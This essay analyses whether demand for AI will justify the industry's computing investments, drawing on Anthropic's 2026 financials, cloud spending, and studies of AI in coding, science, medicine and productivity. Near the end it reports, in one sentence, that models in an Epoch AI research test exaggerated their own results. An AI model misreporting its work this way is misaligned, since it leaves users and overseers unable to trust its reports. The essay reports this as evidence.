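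Suppliers could suffer even if customers keep using AI. Neumann points out that shipyards did well from container ships until orders collapsed after about 1973, while the volume of container trade kept growing for decades. Nvidia's supply commitments of $390 billion leave it exposed to a similar fall in orders. Its customers need new chips only when they are adding capacity or replacing old equipment, and they can postpone both.

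## What uses AI capacity has found so far

By late 2026 customers were spending tens of billions of dollars a quarter on AI. The clearest accounts come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. The table uses figures from its draft prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as collected in *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. The costs for the first two quarters are calculated from the reported totals and ratios.

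| Anthropic in 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Growth on the previous quarter | – | 144% | 47% |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for its latest loss. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and took a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

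Most of the money comes from businesses. More than 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 each over the previous year, and they supplied 74 per cent of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

OpenAI's figures are less complete. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualised, comes to $68 billion, but the two companies count differently. When a customer buys $1 of AI through a cloud company, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost, while OpenAI records only its own share, about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI was also losing far more in its last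 full year, with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

The companies that rent out computing are growing quickly too. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimate that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. Not all of this is for AI. Carpinelli and colleagues noted in January that the big cloud companies do not separate AI from their other services, and thought those services probably still brought in most of the revenue.

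### How much comes from other AI companies

Adding the AI developers' revenue to the cloud companies' revenue counts some money twice. If a bank pays Anthropic $100, Anthropic spends about $58 of it on computing, going by its third-quarter costs. Anthropic and its suppliers together report $158 of revenue, but only the bank's $100 came from someone who wanted to use AI.

In the third quarter this overlap was still modest. Even if Anthropic had paid all of its $9.9 billion in computing costs to cloud companies, that would have made up about 6 per cent of the companies' $168 billion. OpenAI's spending would add to that.

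Future orders depend far more on these two companies. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic. Microsoft, the next largest buyer, has $71 billion. The total includes the full stated value of each contract, including some "up to" amounts that the buyers may never spend.

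Anthropic cannot easily withdraw, because it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). That is about 15 per cent of the $1.8 trillion in signed orders that the three companies report.

Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion, mostly on computing and some of it as late as 2045, but its customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future purchases by the end of September. About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due within a year, slightly more than its annualised revenue. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Michael Levine, the finance chief of the software company Fireblocks, explained why customers are reluctant to commit: "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space". Customers can leave if a better model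 appears, but Anthropic would still have to pay for its data centres.

Anthropic's five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue. Some of its customers build AI into products they sell, so their spending on AI depends on demand for those products. These customers may also become rivals. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same market.

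### Scarce in one place and idle in another

Capacity is scarce at the largest American companies. All three big cloud companies said in late October that they could not add capacity as fast as customers were signing up for it (Sean, 2026, *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud*). Anthropic paid $5 billion for expensive short-term computing to avoid waiting, which is stronger evidence of scarcity than the cloud companies' statements.

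Contracts that require payment regardless of use will make cloud revenue a poorer guide to demand, though, because a cloud company can collect its full fee for machines its customer leaves idle. In the 1990s unlit fibre earned nothing, so the problem showed in the owner's accounts. An AI data centre with a tenant committed to paying could look financially sound until the tenant ran out of money.

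China had large amounts of unused capacity in 2025. *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom* (Caiwei Chen, MIT Technology Review, 2025) cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing capacity was unused. *China plans network to sell surplus computing power in crackdown on data centre glut* (Reuters, 2025) put utilisation at roughly 20 to 30 per cent. Neither figure covers every Chinese data centre. Demand in China has since grown, and Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers rose 45 per cent in the year to its latest quarter.

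Much of this capacity was unsuitable for the demand that came. Local governments and inexperienced investors had put data centres in remote regions with cheap electricity, which works for training a model over several weeks. Demand then shifted towards inference, where customers want quick answers and prefer the machines to be nearby. Because capacity built for training may not suit inference, a country can have a surplus of one and a shortage of the other.

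### Software and AI research

Coding is the best-documented paid use. *Meet the father of Claude*, from inter.capital, puts annualised revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Anthropic put its total annualised revenue at $14 billion that month, so Claude Code brought in about 18 per cent. Coding's full share must be higher, because many programmers use Claude through other companies' tools. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) calls Anthropic's dependence on coding a risk, since revenue would suffer if businesses' use of AI for coding levelled off.

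*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how OpenAI's own staff use AI. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those involving writing code to serve models to users.

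The tasks were real work rather than a benchmark, but researchers chose which ones to give the agents. The true improvement was larger than measured if they assigned harder tasks in October than in March, and smaller if they had learned to avoid tasks that agents fail. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. Supplying that usage costs OpenAI less than the list price, so the figure is not evidence that an outside company would pay as much.

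More code does not necessarily mean better products. Noahpinion's *How much more software do we really need?* quotes the software entrepreneur John Loeber, who knew of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars a month on AI and asked, "Guys, what are you shipping?" Loeber was objecting to waste rather than to the technology, since his own company was getting a lot out of AI for engineering.

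Programmers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025 the research organisation METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, assigning 246 tasks at random to be done with or without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker and colleagues, 2025) found that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the programmers thought it had made them 20 per cent faster. The slowdown is out of date because the models have improved a great deal. When METR tried to repeat the trial, many programmers were unwilling to work without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult. But the gap between the programmers' estimates and the measured times is a reason for caution about every survey of time saved.

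### Mathematics

In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond tests. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach, and Claude did much of the work. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

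The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, which has at least one link to practical computing. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be right only if the general version was true, as the proof has now shown. But encryption software already used a randomised form of the test with a negligible chance of error, so the proof changes little for its users.

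A mathematical result can be among the most important in its field and bring in almost no revenue. Mathematics has a great advantage as a use for AI because a computer can easily check the answer. Few business problems can be checked that way. One famous proof is also little evidence of how much AI helps the average mathematician in an ordinary week.

### Science and medicine

There is survey evidence on the ordinary use of AI across science as a whole. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. The scientists estimated their own savings, and two of the three organisations behind the study sell or develop AI.

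About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. The study concludes that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

Amdahl's law, which describes the limit on how much extra cores can speed up a program, also applies to research projects. If experiments take 60 per cent of the time on a project and AI doubles the speed of everything else, the project goes 1.25 times as fast (1 / (0.6 + 0.2)). If AI did everything else instantly, the project would go only 1.67 times as fast. Laboratories, equipment and patients for trials are complements to AI, and buying more chips does not supply them.

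Medicine has the widest gap between tests of AI and daily practice. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist doctors on simulated cases. Both the system and the doctors had to ask questions and order medical tests before making a diagnosis.

| Simulated cases | AI correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
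| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The second row is more relevant to everyday care, because journals choose unusual cases. Still, unlike in real care, a simulated patient answers every question and a wrong guess harms nobody. Hospitals would also have to decide who is responsible for mistakes and how to fit the system into their work.

Doctors' routine uses of AI are more modest. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors in California to use one of two AI note-taking tools or neither. One tool cut time spent on notes by nearly 10 per cent compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference.

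In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, doctors who read breast scans with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers and did 44 per cent fewer readings. The software recognises patterns in one kind of image and needs very little computing, so its success is hardly evidence of demand for gigawatts of capacity.

### What falling prices do

Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop.

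If every customer kept buying the same quality and sellers passed on the whole saving, usage would have to grow 13-fold in a year, doubling about every 3.2 months, to keep revenue steady. Usage would have to be 169 times as high after two years and about 2,200 times as high after three. The next table shows how revenue would change after one such year at different elasticities.

| Price elasticity of demand | Usage | Revenue |
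|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 times | 0.28 times |
| 1.0 | 13 times | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | 17 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.5 | 47 times | 3.6 times |

Economists have only begun to measure the price elasticity of demand for AI. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that it was just above one in the short run, so falling prices alone would raise revenue only slowly. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) compared models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many of them, and found that a model 10 per cent cheaper had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more usage. This comparison probably greatly understates the elasticity, because more expensive models tend to be better and people use them for that reason. Neither study could capture uses that take years to develop, which provided much of the chip industry's growth.

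Anthropic grew despite cutting its prices. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. At the old prices, the same sales would have brought in about $17.6 billion, so the average price fell by 3.4 per cent while the volume sold rose by 52 per cent. Most of the extra volume must have come from better models, new customers and new products, so these figures do not imply a price elasticity of 15.

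The average price Anthropic charged fell far more slowly than Epoch AI's measure because customers keep moving to better models. Customers who choose Fable 5.1 pay $50 per million tokens of output, five times the $10 Anthropic charges for Sonnet 5.5, even though a cheaper model could do what last year's best one did.

Agents also use far more computation than chatbots. At Sonnet's price, a 500-token answer costs half a cent, while an agent that writes 500,000 tokens over a long job costs $5. A customer who switches from asking questions to delegating work can increase usage a thousandfold, which makes the growth rates in the table more plausible than they look. But the customer's bill also rises a thousandfold, so the job has to be worth the price.

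If demand for better models weakened, perhaps because last year's models were good enough for most work, the average price would start to fall much more like Epoch AI's measure. That would greatly benefit users, but not the companies with $1.4 trillion of computing contracts.

### Productivity in firms and countries

Controlled studies have found substantial gains on particular tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reviews two of the best known. In an experiment with 453 professionals, ChatGPT cut the time spent on writing tasks by 40 per cent and raised the quality of the work by 18 per cent. Among 5,172 customer-support workers at one company, AI raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent. The least experienced workers gained most, while the best gained little speed and sometimes did slightly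 worse work.

Gains on individual tasks have been slow to appear in firms' overall results. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, but the study found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 per cent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

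The results of both studies count against the view that AI had already transformed ordinary businesses by 2025. Both describe the period before the agents of 2026, so they can't show how much the newer models are contributing. Firms also often take years to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electric motors.

National figures are more encouraging but harder to interpret. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in February 2026 that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, roughly double its average over the previous decade. But one good year can have many causes, and the figure may be heavily revised, as the first estimates for 1996 were.

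Daron Acemoglu's forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the usual benchmark for pessimists. He predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. His calculation had three steps:

1. AI could affect about 19.9 per cent of work, weighted by its value.
2. It would be cheap enough to use profitably in 23 per cent of those cases within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all work.
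3. It would save about 27 per cent of labour costs on that work, or 14.4 per cent of total costs. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives 0.66 per cent.

The method is reasonable, but its inputs are out of date. The 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision and depends on cost, which has since fallen faster than most people expected. The 27 per cent came from experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023. Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI would transform scientific research, because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different estimates into the same framework and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's rate.

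*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) estimated from a survey of American workers that generative AI might have raised output per hour by up to 1.3 per cent since late 2022. Labour accounts for roughly 60 per cent of costs, so that would be a gain of about 0.8 per cent in total factor productivity, more than Acemoglu expected in a decade. The estimate relies on what workers report, and the true gain is smaller if they spent some of the saved time on longer breaks or unnecessary documents. Acemoglu's forecast now looks too low, but official statistics do not yet show that it is.

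### Can AI find its own uses?

AI can write software, whereas Intel had to pay people to write software that needed its processors, and electricity could not design a factory. If AI also makes complements cheaper to create, people might find uses for AI capacity faster than they did for any earlier kind.

In the earlier example, a chip maker and a software firm each risked losing 10 by investing alone. If AI cuts the cost of the program from 10 to 1, the software firm risks only 1 by going first. It can afford to try several ideas and drop the ones that fail. This removes much of the waiting problem, at least for uses that need only software.

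AI developers also hope to use AI to improve AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this as Anthropic's core business plan and notes the company's warning that it would lose to rivals if it failed at this. There is evidence that this has begun. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speedup (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

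Better AI research, however, mainly increases the supply of AI by producing more capable models and cheaper answers. A developer that fills its data centres with its own research still needs people outside the industry to want the results. Similarly, SpaceX filled its rockets with its own satellites, but then had to find paying subscribers for the satellite service.

Finding a use is also much less well specified than most of the tasks AI has done best on. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' reports exaggerated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence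 of whether they could have invented it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that people had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had done the earlier work rejected both results. A company looking for new products could have the same problem, with agents that build whatever it asks for but are poor at judging whether it was worth building.

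These were small studies, and models have been improving so quickly that a failure in mid-2026 is weak evidence about 2028. Cheap attempts can also make up for poor judgement if a company can quickly tell good results from bad. Software companies often can, by releasing a product and seeing whether people use it. New drugs and materials take much longer to judge, and many of the scientists in Codreanu's survey already had more ideas than they could test.
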